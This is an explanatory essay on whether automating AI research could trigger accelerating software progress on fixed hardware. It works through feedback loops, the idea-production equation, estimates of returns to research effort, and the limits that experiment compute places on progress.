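# Can better AI research alone set off explosive AI progress, or must chips, power and factories grow too?

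## What feeds back on what when AI improves AI?

Automating artificial intelligence (AI) research means using AI systems to do the work that produces better AI systems: writing code, proposing ideas, running experiments and judging the results. This is well under way. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the companies building the leading models now get most of their code from AI. A system that speeds up this research helps produce a better system, which can speed up the research further. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output returns to it as an input.

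Researchers disagree about whether this loop could make each round of progress arrive sooner than the last. Much of the disagreement is about hardware. A company can use a better training method almost at once, but new chip factories take years to build, so a loop that needed only software could move far faster than one that also needed chips, electricity and construction.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

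Good's argument establishes that the loop exists, but not that it is strong enough to justify the word "unquestionably". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explosion may not happen if ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research at a laboratory and double the efficiency of their successors, so that the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes one and a half times as much work, the larger workforce finishes it in three quarters of the time the last one took. If it takes three times as much work, the workforce needs one and a half times as long. Research is fully automated and improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up in the first and slows down in the second. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which starts from the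 same passage by Good, recasts the issue as a question about growth rates and calls it an open problem.

### Software, hardware and what compute is for

Developers can improve AI by using more computing hardware or through software progress, which covers every other improvement: better algorithms and training methods, better data, and better tools around the finished model. A common measure of software progress is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training computation needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, on one basic measure of how well a model predicts text.

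Compute means computing power from physical chips. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a laboratory with 1,000 chips can do as much as a rival with 2,000 if its algorithms are twice as efficient. This is a simplification, since some algorithms help more in large training runs than in small ones.

A laboratory divides its compute among three uses:

- Training compute produces the model that the company goes on to release.
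- Experiment compute tries out research ideas, most of which never reach a released model.
- Inference compute runs models that have already been trained, whether they are answering customers or working as researchers.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and $1.8 billion on inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took 9.6% of the R&D compute, or about $500 million. That includes GPT-4.5, whose final run probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 top-end chips for three to five and a half months. The other $4.5 billion, about two thirds of the company's total compute spending, paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

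These figures are rough because they are based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection, and Epoch AI had to guess how the company spread its research costs over time. They also count dollars, and chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the gap in calculations is probably smaller than the gap in spending. The pattern also holds at two much smaller Chinese companies. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

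The split between research and serving customers varies more. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic still spent most of its compute budget on R&D in the first half of 2026, and less than a third on serving customers. Some of the R&D share now goes to research that AI itself carries out. Anthropic put that portion at about 12% for one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

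A company with fixed hardware, meaning it could buy no more chips, could still increase its R&D compute once by moving chips from serving customers to research. On OpenAI's 2024 figures, moving all the chips serving customers would have raised R&D compute by a little over a third. With the even split between the two uses in 2025, it would have doubled R&D compute.

### The loops

Economists use elasticities to compare feedback loops. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, while the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more experiment compute makes algorithms improve 0.5% faster, the elasticity is 0.5.

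Every loop is a chain of such links, and one link with an elasticity near zero breaks it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops through which AI could improve AI, and Cunningham and colleagues add a fourth that runs through the wider economy.

In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, training methods and data, which are then used to build better AI systems. The new systems contribute more to research because they are more capable and because the same chips can run more of them. The work is all done on computers, so although experiments and training runs need chips and power, the loop can in principle continue on chips that are already installed. The main delay is training a new model, which Forethought estimated takes about three months. Smaller adjustments to an existing model take much less time.

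In the chip-technology loop, AI would do the thinking needed to design better chips, work now done at firms such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds the machines that make them). But hardware experiments have to take place in laboratories and factories, and a better design adds no computing power until a factory has adopted it and made a stock of new chips. This loop would not need robots, since existing factories and their workers could keep making the chips.

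Chip production is almost entirely physical work. In this feedback loop, AI and robots would mine the materials and build and run the factories. The extra chips would train and run more AI, which could design better robots. This loop has the longest delays because a new chip factory takes years to build, and Forethought expects AI to automate it last.

The fourth loop is revenue. Better AI earns more money, which pays for researchers, chips and chip factories. Anthropic's revenue overtook its spending on compute and infrastructure within a year. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company took in $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and spent $2.3 billion on compute and infrastructure, so investors had to fund about half of that spending. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion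 on compute and infrastructure, though it still made an operating loss.

Revenue adds computing power only when it is spent on hardware, so the revenue loop depends on the same factories as the chip loops. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You traced the company's spending from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A buyer whose spending quadruples each year in such a market is taking a growing share of the supply, and it can't keep doing so once that share is very large.

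Chan and colleagues note a similar feedback loop in chip design, where better computer chips have long powered better design tools without setting off explosive progress. They think AI may differ in how much of the work it could take over. Chip-design tools speed up only part of an engineer's job, but AI systems could come to do nearly all of AI research, so each software advance would speed up almost the whole process that produces the next one.

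### Four outcomes

People use "intelligence explosion" to mean different things. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for AI compressing years of advances into months or less, which a single large jump in speed could achieve without any further acceleration. To separate four outcomes, imagine a laboratory whose algorithmic efficiency doubled every twelve months before AI took over the research. From the day AI takes over, the stock of chips stays the same. The numbers below are illustrative.

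| Outcome | Months needed for each doubling after automation |
|---|---|
| One-off speed-up | 4, 5, 7, 10, … |
| Steady exponential growth | 4, 4, 4, 4, … |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 4, 2, 1.3, 1, … |
| Mathematical singularity | 4, 2, 1, 0.5, … |

A one-off speed-up happens because the laboratory suddenly gains a great many researchers. It then fades because the feedback loop is too weak to offset the growing difficulty of the work, but it can still be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of millions of them, while such companies now employ thousands. If progress fades from a peak of that size, the world may still change a great deal before the slowdown becomes noticeable.

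In steady exponential growth, the feedback loop exactly offsets the rising difficulty of further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call this case a knife-edge because growth would slow if the loop were slightly weaker and accelerate if it were slightly stronger. Exponential growth is fast by everyday standards, but its growth rate is constant.

Acceleration is self-sustaining when the growth rate keeps rising even though no outside input, such as human staff or hardware, grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so rapid progress over those two years is weak evidence that AI research can accelerate itself. Self-sustaining acceleration that comes from software progress alone, on fixed hardware, is called a software intelligence explosion.

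In a singularity, efficiency becomes infinite by a finite date. In the last row of the table, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months (4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on). In the row above it, the doublings also get shorter and shorter, but their total time grows without limit, so efficiency never becomes infinite. Acceleration therefore does not always imply a singularity, although it does in the simplest models, where the strength of the loop never changes. Cunningham and colleagues think that real loops will probably change in strength as one input or another runs short, and that even a temporary spell of acceleration would be notable. No physical machine can become infinitely capable, so an equation that predicts a singularity must stop describing the machine at some point before the date it gives.

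Which of these outcomes could software progress reach on fixed hardware, and which would also need the chip and revenue feedback loops?

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that software alone may well be enough for acceleration. Others expect experiments to limit the pace because, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work. A similar worry is that algorithms improved as fast as they did only because training runs kept growing. Some expect the limit to come from whatever AI cannot speed up, such as research tasks that still need a person or data that only the real world can supply. Forethought considers acceleration much more likely once the feedback loop includes chip design and chip production as well as software.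 Cunningham and colleagues, after a rough calculation with the data available in September 2026, judge that the loops are still too weak to sustain acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

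## When does self-improving research speed up rather than slow down?

Software progress on fixed hardware speeds up if each improvement adds more to the supply of AI researchers than it adds to the difficulty of the next improvement. Most attempts to make this condition exact start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones wrote for whole economies. In industrialized countries over the 20th century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while economic growth stayed roughly constant. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this record contradicts many growth models used at the time, which implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. He changed the standard model to fit the record.

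### The idea equation

Applied to AI, the equation reads:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, the combined input of people, AI researchers and experiments. The constant δ (delta) sets the overall pace. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) determine how the pace changes as R and A grow.

The exponent λ measures how well research divides among people who work at the same time. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the rate of progress. In practice, researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating, which economists call "stepping on toes", so λ is usually below 1. At λ = 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and at λ = 0.4 only 1.3 times. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a pooled analysis of earlier estimates that found fairly strong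 diminishing returns of this kind in R&D generally. Those estimates describe human researchers, and λ could be quite different for automated research. Copies of a single AI model might duplicate more work because they produce similar ideas, or less because they can share results instantly.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of progress into a growth rate:

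growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Every time A doubles, the last factor shrinks. At β = 0.5 it falls to 0.71 of its earlier value, so a staff of constant size takes 1.4 times as long for each doubling as for the one before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

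A laboratory can offset the rising difficulty by hiring. To keep efficiency doubling at regular intervals, it must multiply its research effort by 2^(β/λ) over each doubling, or about 1.8 if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. Steady progress therefore requires a growing staff, which is why long-run growth in Jones's model depends on population growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that stable growth has also required ever more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

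### AI researchers in the equation

Suppose that AI now does all the research, on a fixed stock of compute C. Because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers whenever efficiency doubles, research effort grows in step with efficiency, and with suitable units R = C × A. Putting this into the growth equation gives:

growth rate of A = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

δ and C are constant, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Better algorithms raise the growth rate by supplying more researchers (λ), but finding them uses up the easier ideas, which lowers it (β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last, although progress never stops.

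The same condition can be written as a ratio, r = λ/β, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this ratio the "returns to research". Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The two definitions agree when research effort grows exponentially. Tadepalli shows that A^β grows with the total research done so far, after a deduction for duplicated work. Each doubling of cumulative effort produces λ doublings of that adjusted total, and each of those produces 1/β doublings of A. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, one doubling of cumulative effort produces 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 doublings of efficiency.

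The threshold is 1 because doubling efficiency also doubles the AI workforce. At r = 1.2, a laboratory needs about 1.8 times as much research effort to complete the next doubling in the same time. It has twice as much, so it finishes sooner. At r = 0.8, it needs 2.4 times as much but still has only twice as much, so it finishes later.

The earlier example fits the same rule. It leaves out duplication, so λ is 1. Progress slows down when each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, which makes r about 0.6, and speeds up when each takes one and a half times as much, which makes r about 1.7.

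The idea that better technology leads to more researchers predates the recent economic models. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 2000, who applied it to AI that speeds up improvements in computer hardware. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add a fixed number of human researchers to the AI workforce. This does not change the condition for explosive growth if research effort can keep growing without more compute for experiments, because the human share of the work shrinks as the number of AI researchers grows.

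### A worked example

In this model, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows five imaginary laboratories, each of which takes four months for its first doubling after AI takes over the research.

| λ | β | r | First four doublings, in months | Time for all doublings | Gain in efficiency after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4, 4.3, 4.6, 4.9 | No limit | 7-fold |
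| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | No limit | 8-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4, 3.7, 3.5, 3.2 | About 60 months | 9-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 4, 3.2, 2.6, 2.1 | About 21 months | 16-fold |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 4, 3.7, 3.5, 3.2 | About 60 months | 9-fold |

At λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.933 times as long as the last. If the first takes 4 months, the times form a geometric series that sums to 4/(1 − 0.933), or about 60 months. The equation reaches its singularity at that point, but the figure is better read as a measure of how gradual the acceleration is.

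The speed-up is very gradual at first. After a year, efficiency has risen 9-fold at r = 1.2 and 7-fold at r = 0.8, a difference that would be hard to detect with any existing measure of software progress. After two years, the gains are about 170-fold and 36-fold. At r = 1.2, the doubling time falls from four months to two over 30 months, while efficiency rises about a thousandfold. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3 (r = 2), the same fall takes less than eleven months.

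The last row also has r = 2, but its doublings take the same time as those at r = 1.2. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, while the difference between them determines how quickly the doubling time changes. The length of the first doubling depends on δ and on how much compute the laboratory has.

A higher r can even go with a slower acceleration. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses default values of λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32 for software, so r is 1.25. Starting from a four-month doubling, those values give a total of about 74 months, compared with 60 at r = 1.2. The most reliable empirical estimates are usually of the ratio r, so *GATE* assumes a value for λ and works out β from the two. Such estimates could therefore show that software progress would accelerate without showing whether the acceleration would take one year or five.

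Published trajectories often use λ = 1, which makes this choice easy to miss. Eth and Davidson calculate that at r = 3 each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes one month, the whole series takes 2.7 months. They mention that this ignores stepping on toes. If λ is 0.6, with r still 3, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and the series takes 4.1 months.

Duplication also makes a slowdown more gradual. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last if λ is 1, but only 20% longer if λ is 0.6. Eth and Davidson calculate that even in the steeper slowdown, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year if the first doubling took one month.

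### How far to trust the equation

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so the evidence for the equation comes from other research. Eth and Davidson argue that the equation captures two plausible features of software research: people find the easier ideas first, and a typical idea improves software by some percentage rather than by a fixed amount. They also cite experience curves, in which a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This pattern has held for decades for transistors and solar panels. But experience curves track cumulative production rather than cumulative research, and Eth and Davidson say their choice of equation is one of the more likely places where a mistaken assumption could overturn their analysis.

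The equation also makes every acceleration end in a singularity, with efficiency becoming infinite at a finite date, because it raises A to a constant power. Ord gives an alternative, dA/dt = A × log(A), in which the growth rate, log(A), keeps rising with A but efficiency stays finite at every date. The general test for acceleration, whether the growth rate rises with A, applies to either formula, but the 60 and 21 months in the table depend on the original equation.

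A more basic objection is that R = C × A assumes that having more AI researchers can always make up for their lower quality. Tadepalli points out that under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe. If AI researchers lack a skill that the work requires, running more copies won't add it, and the equation will overstate the strength of the loop.

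Ord sees a possible error in the other direction. When A measures only efficiency, the equation describes what he calls a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. A laboratory could also use its research to make them more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that helped more, so the equation gives something like a lower bound. Eth and Davidson try to include such gains by counting any improvement as a doubling if it raises research output as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would. This is reasonable in principle, but they acknowledge that capability gains are much harder to measure than efficiency gains.

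These two objections are compatible. Tadepalli's applies to work that the AI cannot yet do well, and Ord's applies to an AI that can do all the work and keeps getting better. The AI's capability when the loop begins determines which error is larger.

### The general rule

Research effort may not rise in exact proportion to efficiency. For instance, twice as many AI researchers may bring less than twice the research effort if they have to share the same compute for experiments. To allow for links of any strength, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop, add the results, and check whether the total is above 1.

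The total is the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by 1%. The growth rate is dA/dt divided by A, so it goes up only if dA/dt rises by a larger percentage than A does.

The simple model contains two loops. In the direct loop, existing algorithms affect the search for better ones, with a strength (elasticity) of 1 − β. In the workforce loop, a 1% rise in efficiency produces 1% more AI researchers, who make algorithms improve λ% faster, so the strength is 1 × λ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the total is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and progress accelerates. If a 1% rise in efficiency added only 0.5% to research effort, the workforce loop's strength would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the total would be 0.8, and progress would slow down.

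Cunningham and colleagues also write the condition in terms of r. For research to speed up, the product of r, the elasticity of research effort to AI capabilities, and the elasticity of AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency must be above 1. The two elasticities multiplied together give the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%. In the simple model that figure is 1, so r must be above 1. If it is 0.5, r must be above 2. Determining whether research will speed up therefore requires estimates of both r and how much research effort rises as algorithms improve.

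The literature uses conflicting symbols for these quantities. Whitfill and Wu write φ (phi) for 1 − β, so their condition for the simple model is φ + λ > 1. *GATE* uses φ for β, and Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The conditions are equivalent, though the values differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, λ/β is 2 while Ord's r is 1.3, and φ is 0.7 in Whitfill and Wu's notation but 0.3 in *GATE*'s. From here on, r means λ/β.

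Adding up the loops this way works when algorithmic efficiency is the only thing that accumulates. If chips or data accumulate too, each can contribute to the growth of the others, and the calculation becomes more complicated.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts". If two stages of training each use half of the computation and AI can improve only one of them, early gains in that stage noticeably reduce the total. But even eliminating that stage's computation would only double overall efficiency, because the other half would remain. Some components also have a limit on how much they can improve. If the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations already use chips at 50% of their potential, better programs can at most double the speed. A laboratory could therefore meet the condition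 for self-sustaining acceleration only until such gains ran out.

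## What does the record of AI research say about returns to effort?

If research effort grows in step with efficiency, progress on fixed hardware accelerates when r is above 1. AI does not yet do all of its own research, so nobody can measure r in that setting. Researchers instead estimate r from the years when people did the work, by comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast research effort grew.

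### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubled every nine months while effort doubled every twelve, r would be 12/9, or about 1.3.

The shortcut comes from the idea equation, in which the growth rate of A is δ × R^λ × A^(−β). When efficiency grows at a steady rate, that expression has to stay constant, so the boost from rising effort must exactly offset the drag from ideas getting harder to find:

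λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

Rearranging gives r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R.

The shortcut can go badly wrong without steady growth. A laboratory whose staff never grew would still find some improvements, so dividing its rate of improvement by zero growth in effort would make r infinite, however quickly ideas were getting harder to find.

*Estimating Idea Production* studies Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records. The data include the number of tests developers ran each day and 255 measurements of the program's efficiency between 2013 and 2024. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division puts r at about 2.4, well above the threshold. Fitting the whole equation to the same data gives 0.83, just below the threshold, with a standard error of 0.15. Progress was far from steady, with a jump in efficiency in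 2020, when Stockfish began using a neural network to evaluate positions.

### The published estimates

Few fields have records as detailed as Stockfish's. For four other fields, *Estimating Idea Production* uses only an average rate of improvement over several years, and it measures effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. Its Bayesian method starts with a wide range of possible values for r (90% of the probability lies between 0.03 and 37) and narrows it to those that fit the observed rate. Later estimates for vision and language models use the same method but count papers instead of authors.

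| Field | Measure of effort | Method | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Tests per day | Equation fitted to detailed data | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | Authors | Bayesian | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Computer vision | Papers | Bayesian | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Papers | Bayesian | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Authors | Bayesian | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
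| Linear programming | Authors | Bayesian | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | Authors | Bayesian | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Algorithms in general | US programming jobs and computer science degrees | Growth rates divided | About 4 | None given |
| AI software, with hardware growing | Several | Judgement | None given | 1–4 |
| AI software, with hardware fixed | Several | Judgement | None given | 0.5–2 |
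| Computer vision, adjusted for automated research on fixed hardware | Authors | Judgement | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

The Bayesian ranges each cover 90% of the probability, and most include the threshold of 1. Some of the central estimates are above it and others below. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency gains, 1.07, is also very close to the threshold.

The field with the best data and the fields most relevant to advanced AI give different results. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the most weight to chess because it has the best data, and treats the result as weak evidence against acceleration. Eth and Davidson consider vision more relevant to advanced AI than chess. They also calculated the figure for algorithms in general, dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and degrees. They advise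 taking that figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

They base their own ranges on the vision estimate. They think that improvements made after the main training run could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that gains in capability could plausibly double it again, so their best guess is 1 to 4. They then lower this range to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while hardware was growing.

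The last row of the table starts from the estimate of 1.4 for vision and applies a similar set of adjustments. Capability gains double it to 2.8, and improvements after the main training run raise it to about 4. Allowing for a fixed supply of experiment compute lowers it to 3, and allowing for training runs that no longer grow lowers it to 1.7. A final deduction, for returns that worsen as software approaches its physical limits, leaves 1.2. Every adjustment is a guess, and although they largely cancel out, the estimate reaches about 4 partway through, well above the top of the statistical range for vision (2.42).

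For the economy as a whole, the returns are far lower. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that r was about 0.32 for the United States, which means that doubling research effort raised productivity by about a quarter. *Estimating Idea Production* finds about 0.25 with the same data. The returns are much higher for computer hardware. Eth and Davidson cite earlier estimates by Davidson of about 7 for hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though they say these may be somewhat too high. An r above 1 would therefore be unusual for research in general, but not for computing.

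### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of r for language models have mostly relied on a figure from 2024, when Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level falls about threefold each year. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold reduction since GPT-2, which is a similar rate of roughly 2.5 times a year. But a 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The higher figure covers all of training, including the later stages that teach models to reason through problems, which the 2024 estimate left out.

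Going from a threefold to a tenfold gain a year roughly doubles r if the estimate of research effort stays the same. r compares growth rates, and a threefold gain is about 1.6 doublings while a tenfold gain is about 3.3. Doubling r would lift most of the central estimates in the table well above 1.

The evidence for either rate is poor. One method picks a level of performance on some benchmark and tracks how much training computation the models that reach it have used over time. Few models have both a known training cost and a comparable score, so a single pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the training computation, which implies that training becomes more than 200 million times as efficient each year.

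The other main method fits a statistical model to computation, performance and release dates. The 2024 estimate assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, which is false. According to the Epoch AI essay, one critic argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. Developers also tune their AI models to do well on benchmarks, so both methods may overstate progress on ordinary work.

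A direct comparison gives some support to a rate of several times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the difference implies a gain of two to five times a year. The essay uses a higher figure, tenfold, partly because of progress in later training stages, and says that progress may have sped up only recently. If so, dividing the new rate by the growth of effort in earlier years would make r look too high. Some of the measured gain comes from better data, and some from algorithms that help much more in large training runs, so the tenfold figure is not purely a return on research effort.

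Nearly all of these estimates measure the computing power needed to train a model. The number of AI researchers that a laboratory can run depends on the computing power needed to use a trained model, and Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether research effort reduces the two at similar rates. Both fell at similar rates in image recognition, at least. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's findings that training efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, and running efficiency every 15 months between 2012 and 2017.

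### What counts as research effort?

Counting authors or papers gives a student's first publication the same weight as the work of a leading laboratory, and it leaves out the computing power that researchers used. The result also depends on which fields are counted. Language models rely on residual connections, which pass information between distant layers of a network, but a count of language papers excludes the computer vision research that produced them. A wider count would include more of this borrowed work, but it would usually grow more slowly, because a young field grows quickly from a small base. Slower growth in measured effort leads to a higher estimate of r.

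Cunningham and colleagues measure effort inside companies instead. They average the growth rates of staff, experiment compute and the inference compute used for research, weighted by each input's share of research spending. These shares should roughly reflect how much each input matters, because a company will keep moving money to whichever input yields more progress until an extra dollar buys the same amount of progress from each input.

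Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute has a weight of two thirds, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. With efficiency tripling each year, r is then just below 1, about half the estimate from counting papers for the same kind of AI.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r, with effort measured in papers | r, with effort measured by OpenAI's staff and compute |
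|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.9 | 0.96 |
| 10-fold | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 6.7 | 3.4 |

The table scales the original estimates in proportion to the growth rate of efficiency, so it is approximate. The company measure has its own bias, because OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly at universities, so including universities would raise r again.

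### Staff and hardware grew together

The two columns of the table also measure slightly different things. The first attributes all the progress to researchers, while the second attributes it to researchers and compute together. In the second case, a larger AI workforce on fixed chips would increase only part of the research effort. If labour has a weight of one third, a 1% rise in efficiency would add only a third of 1% to research effort, so r would have to be above 3 for progress to accelerate, a threshold that even tenfold yearly gains would not meet.

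Spending shares may be a poor guide to how much labour matters, but the historical record provides little other evidence. Chan and colleagues warn that existing estimates come from a period of rapid growth in compute, and may attribute to software research gains that more compute produced or made possible. When two quantities rise together, their effects are hard to separate. In the data on the American economy, research effort and productivity were so closely correlated that 67 years of figures held about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. *Estimating Idea Production* could not even rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity.

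Suppose that in early 2025, in round figures, algorithms were improving 3.5-fold a year while hardware grew fourfold and the number of researchers, adjusted for quality, doubled. Doubling the number of researchers does not double the pace of research, so it counts here as a 1.6-fold rise in labour. A plausible guess is that with a tenth of the compute, the researchers would have worked 2.5 times more slowly. Because 10^0.4 is about 2.5, that gives compute an elasticity of 0.4 and leaves 0.6 for labour.

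Research effort then grew about 2.3-fold a year, which makes r about 1.5. If each doubling of efficiency doubles the supply of AI labour, r must be above 1/0.6, or about 1.7, for progress to accelerate on fixed hardware, so 1.5 falls slightly short. If algorithms were improving fourfold a year instead of 3.5-fold, r would be almost exactly at the threshold.

Changing only the guess about labour gives quite different answers:

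| Weight of labour in research effort | r | r needed for acceleration on fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.33 | 1.2 | 3 |

Giving labour more credit strengthens the case for acceleration both by raising r, because labour grew more slowly than hardware, and by lowering the value r must reach. The calculation leaves out gains in capability. If these double the benefit of each software improvement, as Eth and Davidson think plausible, the middle row would pass the test comfortably, but the last row would still fail.

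Sceptics have a more basic reply, which is that AI has advanced by expanding hardware and staff and improving algorithms all at once. The record contains no long period in which algorithms improved quickly while hardware and staff stayed fixed. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. On this view, an r of 1.5 measures what laboratories gain from expanding all their inputs together, and is weak evidence of what they would gain from adding labour alone.

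This is a good reason to distrust any estimate that attributes all of the progress to researchers. It is a weaker objection to the calculation with separate weights, which already attributes much of the progress to compute. Recent experience is also some evidence against the strongest form of the reply, since the Epoch AI essay observes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. But laboratories were still adding chips for experiments, so that year did not test whether progress continues on fixed hardware.

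## Can more researchers make up for a fixed supply of experiments?

Researchers can rarely tell in advance which ideas for better algorithms will work, so they have to test them, which takes chips. If AI took over the research at a laboratory with fixed hardware, the laboratory would have far more researchers but no more chips for their experiments. The added researchers could plan experiments better and waste fewer of them, but only up to a point. After that, each gain would take more experiments than the last because ideas get harder to find, and progress would slow down however many researchers the laboratory had. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this argument the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but concludes that the limit probably wouldn't matter early on.

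The simple model leaves the objection out. Epoch AI warned that the model overstates the case for acceleration if better software does little to reduce the computation that experiments need.

### A ceiling on research effort

Both sides of this debate use a formula that economists call a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, K is experiment compute, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. α (alpha) is the weight on compute, and ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory minimising its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher.

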